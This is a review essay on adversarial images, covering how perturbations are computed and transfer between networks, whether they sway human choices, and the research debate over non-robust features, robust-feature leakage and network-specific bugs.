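# Semantic features or imperceptible noise: how adversarial images influence human choices

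## The question and four possible explanations

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a computer vision system misclassifies it. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a neural network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. Such errors seemed to show a basic difference between machine and human vision, because people still report seeing a panda.

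Experiments have since found that adversarial images can also influence people's choices. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that the images shifted the choices of people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a slight shift, again towards the category that the networks wrongly chose, in people who could look for as long as they liked.

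Why this happens is much less clear. The alterations may add faint but real traces of another category, such as fur or the outline of an ear. They may instead exploit a flaw that human and machine vision share, or simply degrade the image. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the images are made.

### How a perturbation is computed

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each category on a fixed list. The program receives the picture as numbers between 0 and 255, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A colour image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these numbers. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels most of the training photographs correctly. The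 usual training collection, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories. Many are dog breeds or other fine divisions that ordinary viewers do not know, so experimenters add the probabilities of all the breeds to get a single probability for "dog".

Since every step is arithmetic, anyone who has the weights can work out how the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for each number in the picture. An attacker uses this gradient to change the picture while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses a gradient to improve the weights.

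In a targeted attack the attacker starts from a picture of one category (the original class) and chooses another (the target class). The aim is to reduce the cost

J(x) = −log P(target class | x),

which approaches zero as the network's probability for the target class approaches one. Elsayed and colleagues did this in small steps, each of the form

xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε ).

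The sign function keeps only the direction in which each number should move, and α sets the size of the move, which was two brightness levels in their study. The clip function then keeps each number within ε of its value in the original picture x₀. The final pattern of changes is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack works the same way but only pushes the picture out of its original class, into any other class.

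Some studies limit the total change over the whole image instead of the change at each pixel. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, allowed a total change of up to 30, measured as the straight-line distance between two images whose values run from 0 to 1. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart on that measure. A total of 30 equals a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale, although the attack may change some pixels far more than that and others hardly at all.

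Goodfellow and colleagues used a single weighted sum to explain why changing each pixel by one or two levels can affect a network. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Each change is tiny, but n is in the hundreds of thousands, so the changes add up. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its changes cancel on average. A perturbation can therefore look like camera grain even though its changes, unlike those of grain, are aligned with the network's weights.

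All of this requires access to the network's weights, which nobody has for a human brain. Any effect on people must therefore come by transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one system also affects another system that wasn't used to compute it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured transfer among five networks. Untargeted perturbations transferred well, and the networks that had not been attacked classified only 5 to 39% of the altered pictures correctly. Targeted perturbations transferred poorly, with a second network giving the intended label to between 0 and 4% of the pictures.

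The ensemble attack addressed this by optimising a single perturbation to mislead several networks at once. The 2016 study optimised pictures against four networks and tested them on a fifth, which assigned the target label to 11–46% of them, depending on which network was held out. The ensemble perturbations were larger than the single-network ones, but enlarging the single-network ones had not made their target labels transfer. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues built ensembles of up to 64 networks and found that transfer kept rising as they added networks. Judged by eye, the perturbations also looked more like the target class as the ensemble grew, though the study did not test this with human raters.

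That progression made an effect on people plausible. A pattern that misleads ten differently built networks is unlikely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that it may carry information about the target class itself.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

People often describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, but this conflates three properties that don't determine one another: whether a viewer can see that the image has changed, whether they can recognise what the change depicts, and whether the change affects their choice.

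The panda perturbation fails on the first two counts. It changes each pixel by less than one brightness level, which is too little for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, and Elsayed and colleagues note that magnifying it reveals no structure that people recognise. Visible changes can be just as meaningless. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a very simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, which raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is easy to see, but its pattern does not look related to 3s or 7s.

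Researchers can test directly whether people can see a perturbation. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025), a study of brain responses, used a pilot discrimination task to confirm that its smallest perturbations fell below the threshold at which people notice noise. An image's success at fooling networks can't replace such a test. *SCOOTER* (2025), which presents a framework for having people evaluate adversarial images, found that human ratings of how imperceptible an image was were largely unrelated to how many networks it fooled.

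An effect on choice is a separate matter, and measuring it takes a forced-choice task, in which a person must pick one of the options offered even when none seems right. Nobody calls a perturbed photograph of an omelet a cat, so Veerabadran and colleagues showed two versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a cat. The obvious content of the picture cannot answer that question, so a preference too weak to change how anyone would describe the picture unprompted can show up over many trials.

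The human studies used perturbations from more than twice to more than forty times the size of the panda perturbation that made the phenomenon famous. Veerabadran and colleagues used 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels with unlimited viewing, and found a reliable shift even at 2. Elsayed and colleagues used 32 and 40 with brief viewing. They chose 32 as large enough to notice on the screen but small enough that a person with time to look would still name the original class, so perturbations at the upper end of the range should not be called "imperceptible".

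### The explanations and what each predicts

The least interesting possible explanation is that the perturbation damages the image. If it smudges a cat's whiskers and breaks up the outline of its face, a hurried viewer has less to go on and makes more mistakes. When the only options are "cat" and "dog", every one of those mistakes is a "dog" response, so damage alone looks like a bias towards the target class.

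Experimenters can get around this in two ways. They can offer two wrong options, such as asking a person to call an airplane a cat or a dog, so that damage gives no reason to prefer either. They can also mirror the perturbation before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. Mirroring nearly eliminates the effect on networks. In the 2018 study, the targeted perturbations succeeded on 57–89% of pictures against networks outside the ensemble, and the mirrored ones on no more than 1.5%. But Veerabadran and colleagues point out that mirroring doesn't fully control for damage in people, because a perturbation may happen to cover exactly the regions that distinguish a cat from a dog, while its mirror image covers something unimportant.

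Feature injection is the hypothesis that the perturbation adds faint category features of the target class. A category feature is any pattern that people can recognise as belonging to a category, such as fur, an ear or a wheel. On this account, the viewer responds sensibly to weak evidence that is really in the picture. Elsayed and colleagues saw some support for this in earlier attacks designed to work from many viewpoints. One of these attacks made networks label a cat as a computer, and parts of the altered image look computer-like to people too.

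A third explanation is that adversarial images contain evidence for a category but no recognisable parts of it. Photographs of a category have statistical regularities that help to predict the label without being parts of the object. Some are crude. Elsayed and colleagues removed pictures with large green lawns from their cat and dog images because almost all of them showed dogs. According to the hypothesis of shared sensitivity to image statistics, much finer regularities in how groups of pixels vary together influence people, although nobody could name them. Veerabadran and colleagues favour this interpretation of their results. It builds on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the errors of networks to patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people.

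The last possibility is a shared flaw, meaning a bug that human and machine vision have in common. A bug is a response to a pattern that does not predict the category in natural images at all. (Gaziv and colleagues use "bugs" more loosely, for any large human reaction to a small change.) *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial bugs as blind spots of one particular set of weights, and there is no reason to expect such a blind spot to recur in a second network, let alone in a brain. A shared flaw would therefore need a common cause, such as a shortcut that any system trained on natural scenes tends to learn.

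Another test uses robust networks, which developers train on perturbed images until small perturbations no longer change their answers. This training discourages a network from relying on brittle patterns, so a successful attack should require more substantial changes. If those changes are category features, they should influence people's choices more than an ordinary network's perturbations do under the same limit on perturbation size. The test is limited because robust networks are not stand-ins for human viewers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that robust networks disagree with people about ambiguous pictures more than people disagree with one another.

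The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of the human effect.

| Explanation | Mirrored perturbation | Direction of errors | Magnified perturbation | Perturbation from a robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | About as harmful as the unmirrored one, unless the damage falls on telling details | No preference for the target class between two wrong options | Noise, or blotches over important regions | No special pull towards the target class |
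| Feature injection | Weaker, but some pull may survive | Towards the target class | Recognisable parts or textures of the target class | Stronger pull and clearer features |
| Shared image statistics | Weaker where the pattern depends on its fit with the picture | Towards the target class | Structure that people cannot name | Weaker pull, because training discouraged use of brittle patterns |
| Shared flaw | Weaker where the flaw depends on fit with the picture | Towards the target class, if both systems err alike | Nothing recognisable | Weaker pull, if training removed the flaw |

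A weak effect in the mirror test counts against general damage but does not distinguish among the other three explanations. Injected features could keep some of their influence after mirroring, because a dog's ear flipped left to right is still a dog's ear and fur still looks like fur in any orientation. A feature made by reworking edges already in the picture would be lost.

A more serious gap is that the last two rows are almost the same. Image statistics and a shared flaw both predict errors towards the target class from patterns that nobody can recognise. They differ in whether the pattern helps to predict the category in ordinary, unaltered photographs. Experiments that only show people perturbed pictures cannot establish this, so the evidence has to come from studies of networks and their training images.

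The explanations are also not mutually exclusive. One perturbation can smear a cat's face and add a hint of muzzle in the same place. Feature injection and shared statistics may not even differ in kind. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), in restating the 2019 account, describes the imperceptible patterns of other classes as "injected" into the image, so the two hypotheses can share a mechanism and differ only over whether people could recognise what was injected. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) goes further and proposes that many of the brittle patterns are small, highly predictive pieces of recognisable features, such as the nose of a dog or the whiskers of a cat. Enough of these pieces together can look like a cat, even though a few pixels of whisker are unrecognisable. If that is right, whether a magnified perturbation shows a category feature depends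 partly on how large the pieces are and how closely someone looks.

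## Predictive patterns that people do not notice: the non-robust-features account

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns that attacks exploit also help to classify ordinary photographs. They argued that networks rely on such patterns because training rewards only correct answers. A tail or a pair of ears is no more useful to a network than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

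### Features, usefulness and robustness

The definitions assume a task with two categories, such as dog and cat, coded as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a single number. A measure of how furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could describe in words. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 over all pictures.

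A feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

E is the average over all labelled pictures. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the formula means that the feature points towards the right category on average, by at least ρ. An average near 0 means that the feature is barely informative, and an average of 1 would mean that it gives the label exactly.

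A feature is robustly useful if

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Here Δ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. For each picture, an attacker picks the perturbation δ from this set that most reduces the feature's agreement with the right category. The feature is robust if it still points towards the right category by at least γ on average. A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but under this attack its average agreement drops below zero, which means it points the wrong way.

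A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to choose a class. Ordinary training picks whatever weights reduce errors on unaltered pictures, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Robust training does, because relying on any feature that the attacker can reverse leads to errors on altered pictures.

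### Why small changes add up

The point that Goodfellow and colleagues made about tiny aligned changes also explains how an attacker can reverse a useful feature. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, with its n = 150,528 numbers, take a fine pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each number, and compute the score

S(x) = (± x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± xₙ) / √n.

An attacker who raises each number by ε where the sign is plus, and lowers it by ε where the sign is minus, shifts the score by nε/√n = √n · ε, or about 388ε. Noise of the same size, which raises or lowers each number by ε at random, typically shifts the score by only ε.

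How much this matters depends on how widely the score varies among ordinary photographs. Suppose, for illustration, that the fine pattern's score has a standard deviation of 100 and a usefulness of 0.5. Changing every number by one brightness level shifts the score by 388, or 3.9 standard deviations, and usefulness falls from 0.5 to about −3.4.

If all the signs are plus instead, the score measures the picture's overall brightness. The attacker's shift is still 388ε, but photographs differ far more in brightness than in a fine pattern. If their average brightness has a standard deviation of 30 levels, a change of ε moves the feature by only ε/30 standard deviations. If its usefulness again starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.23 at ε = 8, so brightness is a robust feature under that budget. At ε = 32 its usefulness falls to −0.57, which makes it a non-robust feature.

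Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified case in which each category forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The best classifier in this case gives a lot of weight to directions in which pictures hardly vary, because even a small difference between the categories stands out in them. Small changes in those same directions are also the most effective for an attacker. Robust training in this model in effect treats the low-variance directions as noisier than they are, so the classifier gives them less weight.

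### Training on labels that look wrong

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used two image collections to test whether perturbations contain anything that helps to classify real photographs. CIFAR-10 has pictures 32 pixels square, divided equally among ten categories. Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

They began by training an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs. For each training photograph, they then chose a target class and computed a small perturbation that made the network predict that class. They limited the total change to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on restricted ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, either limit comes to about 2 levels on the 0–255 scale. They replaced each altered picture's correct label with its target label, so a cat that the network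 now classified as a deer was labelled "deer", although people would still see a cat. They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They built two versions of the new training set. In one, they chose each target label at random, so a picture's visible content was almost unrelated to its new label. In the other, they replaced every category with the next one on the list, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all deer were labeled "dogs".

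| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on unaltered restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because the groups are very unequal in size, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 original categories.

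The fixed-target result is more striking, even though the accuracy is lower. In that training set, the visible content predicts the label perfectly, but by a shifted rule that gives every class the wrong label. A network that learned to recognise cats by their ears and whiskers would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and followed the shifted rule on only 16.2%.

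When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of the photographs and followed the shifted rule on 65.5%. Small perturbations of a robust network evidently contained little that a new network could use. With random targets, however, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy, a first sign that some robust features had leaked into that training set.

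The basic finding has held up. A network trained on the random-target set also reached 55% accuracy on a newer set of CIFAR-10-style test photographs, and one trained on the fixed-target set reached 44%. In a 2026 replication on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explained why this is evidence against bugs being the whole explanation. If the first network had been responding to something irrelevant to real photographs, the second would have learned the same irrelevant response and failed the test. They did not claim that bugs never occur or that the photographs alone are responsible.

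In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the brittle patterns. For each training photograph, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and altered it until a robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to the photograph. They then gave the altered picture the photograph's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures classified 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could make a total change of 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 4.5%. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from what is in the training pictures. The protection is limited, though. In the 2026 replication, a network trained on such pictures kept 42% accuracy against changes of 3 levels per pixel but only 2% against changes of 8.

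*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same patterns in unaltered photographs. It compares an ordinary network with a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On 10% of them, only the ordinary network was right, and filtering out fine detail cut its accuracy on that group from 100% to 24%. On another 4%, only the robust network was right, and a milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 32%, which suggests that fine detail had been misleading it. Selection probably explains part of both shifts, because any disturbance will flip some borderline answers. Still, the pattern fits the non-robust-features account, with fine detail often helping an ordinary network and sometimes hurting it.

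Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail from misclassified photographs onto other photographs. The wrong answer transferred in only 0.17% of cases. If the patterns in adversarial perturbations depend as heavily on how they fit the picture, mirroring a perturbation should destroy most of its effect, even when the pattern is genuinely predictive.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation for why networks can learn from relabelled pictures. They start from the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then trigger one feature by slightly activating many unrelated ones that overlap with it. On this view, the relabelled pictures are informative because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves. In small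 artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap generally made a network easier to attack, but they could not vary the overlap directly in a full image classifier. If they are right, a perturbation looks like noise because of how a particular network stores its features, and we have less reason to expect a brain to respond to it.

### Why perturbations transfer

The account gives a simple explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same predictive patterns, including the brittle ones, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will mislead both.

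Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-target pictures made with one network, then compared the results with how often that network's perturbations fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool. The relation held for targeted perturbations too, which is relevant because the human experiments look for a pull towards a particular category. Five designs is a small sample, but the result links transfer to learning something that works on real photographs.

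All these networks learned from labelled pictures, however, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found that this makes a large difference. Its 2023 experiments used training pictures meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They compared training with labels to three methods that need none: matching different views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to a network trained by the same method on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 79% of normal performance for robust features and 31% for non-robust ones. Perturbations also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

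People do not learn to see by sorting a million labelled photographs into fixed categories. If non-robust features are useful mainly to systems trained that way, the fact that two such networks share them is weak evidence that human vision uses them too.

### What the account claims about people

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". They kept the perturbations small, saw that the altered pictures looked nearly identical to the originals, and inferred that whatever the networks had learned from must be meaningless to people. They did not test this with human viewers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the same inference for medical images and treats unrecognisability as a side-effect of brittleness.

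Brittleness and incomprehensibility are different properties. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on the photographs, the labels and the budget, and people affect this only by choosing the budget. For example, a cat's faint whiskers might be easy to reverse with a small change but still easy to recognise once magnified. Overall brightness is hard to reverse, but people would not call it part of a dog.

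*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people might miss these features because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. In the human experiments, a pattern too fine for the eye to register cannot affect anyone's choice, but one that the visual system registers may do so even if the viewer cannot make sense of it.

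In tests, people's ability to recognise what is in a perturbation has depended on how the perturbation was made. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged perturbations from 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, and amplified the result. People who saw only the amplified pattern chose the right category from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, against 5% for guessing. This shows that a perturbation that looks meaningless can contain recognisable structure.

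Menn and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why networks can learn from relabelled pictures. The evidence for that is weaker, because they tested untargeted perturbations, in which people recognised the object already in the photograph, with its contrast reversed. For targeted perturbations, the kind used in the relabelled sets, they show examples such as a Siamese cat that gained more orange fur and clearer stripes when the target was "tiger".

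### How the budget changes what counts as robust

Keeping the changes to an image small does not guarantee that people are unaffected. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, and describe changes of 32 as clearly visible and often large enough to alter the label a person would give. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the 8-level limit with a small group of people. They used their best robust network to attack CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 8, and estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the results.

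A network's robustness falls quickly as the budget grows. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a network trained to resist changes of 8 levels classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at that budget, 14.2% at 16 and 1.4% at 32. Training with a larger budget can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Addepalli and colleagues doubled the training budget from 8 to 16 levels, this accuracy fell from 81% to 65% under a standard method. They explain the loss with the example of a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16 levels. The network is still trained to answer "frog", which teaches it to ignore features that people would use.

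The word "robust" therefore means little without the budget, and budgets are hard to compare across studies. The same ε also lets an attacker cause a larger shift on a larger picture. The shift of 388ε in the earlier example would be only 55ε on a CIFAR-10 picture. In a picture 224 pixels square, changing every number by 2 levels gives a total change of 3, the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used for restricted ImageNet. Changing every number by 32 levels, the budget in one of the brief-viewing experiments of Elsayed and colleagues, would give a total change of 49. Many features that are robust under the first limit could be non-robust under the second.

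### Two readings of a human response

If people do lean towards the target class, a defender of the account could reply in two ways. One reply is that the perturbation contained robust features, perhaps because the budget was large enough to alter patterns that people normally use. Human vision would then work much as Ilyas and colleagues assumed. The other is that people also use non-robust features, but only weakly and without being able to name them. "Incomprehensible" would then have to mean that people cannot recognise the pattern, even though it can affect them.

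The first reply can hold even when the perturbation is very small. Robust features are by definition those that a small change cannot reverse, but a small change can still shift them. In the brightness example, a change of 2 levels moves the feature by about 0.07 standard deviations, which is far too little to change a classification from cat to dog but could be enough to influence a forced choice between two versions of the same photograph. The shift in people's choices that Veerabadran and colleagues found at 2 levels is therefore compatible with either reply.

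With both replies available, the account fits almost any human result. If people respond to the perturbation, either it carried robust features or people use non-robust ones. If they do not respond, non-robust features are incomprehensible to people, as Ilyas and colleagues said. The relabelled pictures are good evidence about networks either way, but the claim about people needs predictions that separate the two replies in advance. Comparing robust and ordinary networks provides such a prediction. If the robust networks' perturbations influence people more, that would favour the reply that the perturbations carried robust features, while a weaker influence would favour the reply that people use non-robust ones.

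## Leaked features, entangled features and bugs

Networks can learn from relabelled pictures, but this does not show what the perturbations contain. They might hold faint traces of recognisable features, small pieces of them, or patterns unconnected with anything people see. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, each with a reply, and researchers are still testing the objections in them.

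### Leakage of robust features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the new networks had partly learned from robust features. A perturbation shifts such features slightly, and a network can learn from these shifts if they always go towards the assigned label.

In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues describe a single feature that equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. An attacker can move it by at most 0.1, which never changes its sign, so the feature is robust. Suppose the labels are random and the attacker pushes each picture towards its label, with "cat" coded as +1 and "dog" as −1.

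| Picture | Assigned label | Feature before | Feature after | Feature × label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | +1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | +1 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1 | −1.1 | +1.1 |

Before the attack, the last column would average zero. Afterwards it averages 0.1, which is easy to detect across thousands of training pictures. A network that learned only that higher values go with "cat" would classify every unaltered photograph correctly, because real cats and dogs differ on this feature by 2.

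Fixed targets remove this possibility. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat", only the two middle rows remain, and the average is −0.9. The perturbation has weakened the misleading association slightly, from −1, but a network that relied on the feature would still learn to associate it with the wrong class and would misclassify every real photograph.

Goh measured the leak on CIFAR-10 with ten features from a robust linear classifier. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so one can calculate exactly how far a total change of 0.25 could move it. A linear model that used only these features scored 23.5% on unaltered photographs after training on the random-target pictures, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target ones. Guessing would score 10%, so the random-target pictures leak robust features, but there is no sign of a leak in the fixed-target ones.

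Goh compares the two scores with full-network accuracies of 88% and 44%. But the 88% matches the restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so leakage may explain more of the random-target result than the comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, because a deep robust network could probably extract more than ten weighted sums can. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and said they had designed the fixed-target set partly to control for leakage.

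Leakage is a contaminant in that debate, but it could cause the effect in the human experiments, since a forced choice might reveal shifts this small.

### Entangled and mixed features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many brittle patterns are small pieces of recognisable features. They may instead be artefacts of the image collection that are unrelated to the visible object.

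To decide between the two, the researchers trained networks on random-target and fixed-target pictures. They then rebuilt the test photographs so that only a robust network's features could help classify them. If brittle patterns were independent of robust ones, a network trained on the random-target pictures should do no better than chance, apart from any leakage. A network trained on fixed targets should do worse than chance, because it learned to associate the robust features with the wrong classes.

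On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 photographs, the random-target network scored 21–23% and the fixed-target network 11–14%, against 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored 24–31% and 22–24%, against 11% for guessing. Leakage cannot explain the fixed-target scores, which were only slightly above the guessing rate on CIFAR-10 but about twice that rate on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is good evidence that at least some brittle patterns overlap with robust ones.

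*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported a related effect in 2026. The researchers trained an ordinary network on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features, then used that network to rebuild pictures again. The new pictures no longer resembled the objects named in their labels. The network had apparently learned brittle patterns from within the robust features, as expected if robust features are partly made of such patterns.

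Entanglement helps explain how a perturbation could influence people without looking like anything. The human visual system presumably responds to nose texture as part of recognising a dog, even if nobody would recognise an isolated patch of it. The experiment involved no human viewers, so it did not test whether the pieces are large enough to influence people.

A different kind of combination could mislead researchers about what a perturbation contains. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a feature can satisfy the definition of "useful but non-robust" by combining a robust useful part with a brittle useless one. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels,

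usefulness under attack = ordinary usefulness − largest shift the attacker can cause,

with both terms measured in standard deviations of the feature.

In the earlier illustration, overall brightness had a usefulness of 0.5, and a change of one brightness level moved it by only 0.03 standard deviations. The same change moved the fine pattern of plus and minus signs by 3.9. If the fine pattern doesn't help predict the category and is uncorrelated with brightness, adding the two in equal parts and rescaling gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.35, which falls to about −2.4 under attack. This feature counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from brightness and nearly all of its vulnerability to attack comes from the fine pattern. An attack on it would mostly add a pattern unrelated to cats or dogs.

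Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their fixed-target experiment rules them out as the explanation for its result. If mixtures were the explanation, the attack would have changed only the useless part and left the robust part paired with the wrong label, so the new networks would have failed on real photographs. This reply is convincing for the experiment as a whole, but it does not show that every perturbation was free of useless patterns. Goh considers it an open problem to find a definition that separates the two cases.

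### Perturbations that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that contain almost nothing of use to another network. A standard attack on a photograph of a dog, aimed at "airplane", may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Other networks have also learned that association, so the perturbation affects them too. Nakkiran removed such shared patterns by attacking one network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starting points, to keep giving the original label. The attack minimises

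−log P(target | x) for the attacked network − the average of log P(original class | x) over the other ten.

Any pattern that pushes all the networks towards "airplane" lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack favours changes that only the attacked network responds to. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels.

| Measure | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
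|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Newly trained network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs, after training on fixed-target pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels, after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The perturbations also failed to fool the newly trained networks in the second row, which were not among the ten. The lower half of the table shows the results of repeating the relabelling experiment. Networks trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned almost nothing from the perturbations and relied on the visible content, which predicted the shifted labels perfectly. They therefore applied the same shift to most real photographs and labelled them wrongly.

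A second demonstration used images that were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise and one label in ten wrong. On a scale from −1 to +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a neural network had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. It had been robust after a single pass through the training images. The images contained no brittle patterns that predicted the correct label, so the network's weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

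Ilyas and colleagues replied that the non-transferring perturbations fitted the trend across their own five network designs, where less transfer went with less learning.

### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Nakkiran had to add a special term to obtain pure bugs, which leaves open how often standard attacks produce them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers a measure. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and averaged their output probabilities. They then calculated how far the perturbation moved this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

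score = (distance between the answers to the original and altered picture) / (typical distance between the answers to ordinary photographs of the two classes).

A score of 1 means that the altered picture changes the other networks' responses as much as a real photograph of the target class would. A score near 0 means that only the attacked network has changed its answer, which the researchers treat as the sign of a bug. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

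| Perturbation budget (levels) | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32 | not reported | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, bugs dominate only at the smallest budget, where most attacks fail. As the budget grows, the attack increasingly changes patterns that the other networks also use. Robust networks show the same shift at much larger budgets. Photographs of house numbers showed a similar progression for an ordinary network, from 34.7% at 3 levels to 1.2% at 16.

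A separate test used the random changes that the networks had seen in training, such as mirroring, cropping, slight rotation and altered colours. Training teaches a network to give the same answer despite these changes, so a predictive pattern should survive them. At a budget of 16 levels, 95.1% of standard adversarial pictures kept the target label after such a change. Of the pictures made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% reverted to their original label and only 3.9% kept the target. (The change here applies to the whole altered picture, so the perturbation stays aligned with what it was made for. The mirror control in human experiments flips only the perturbation.)

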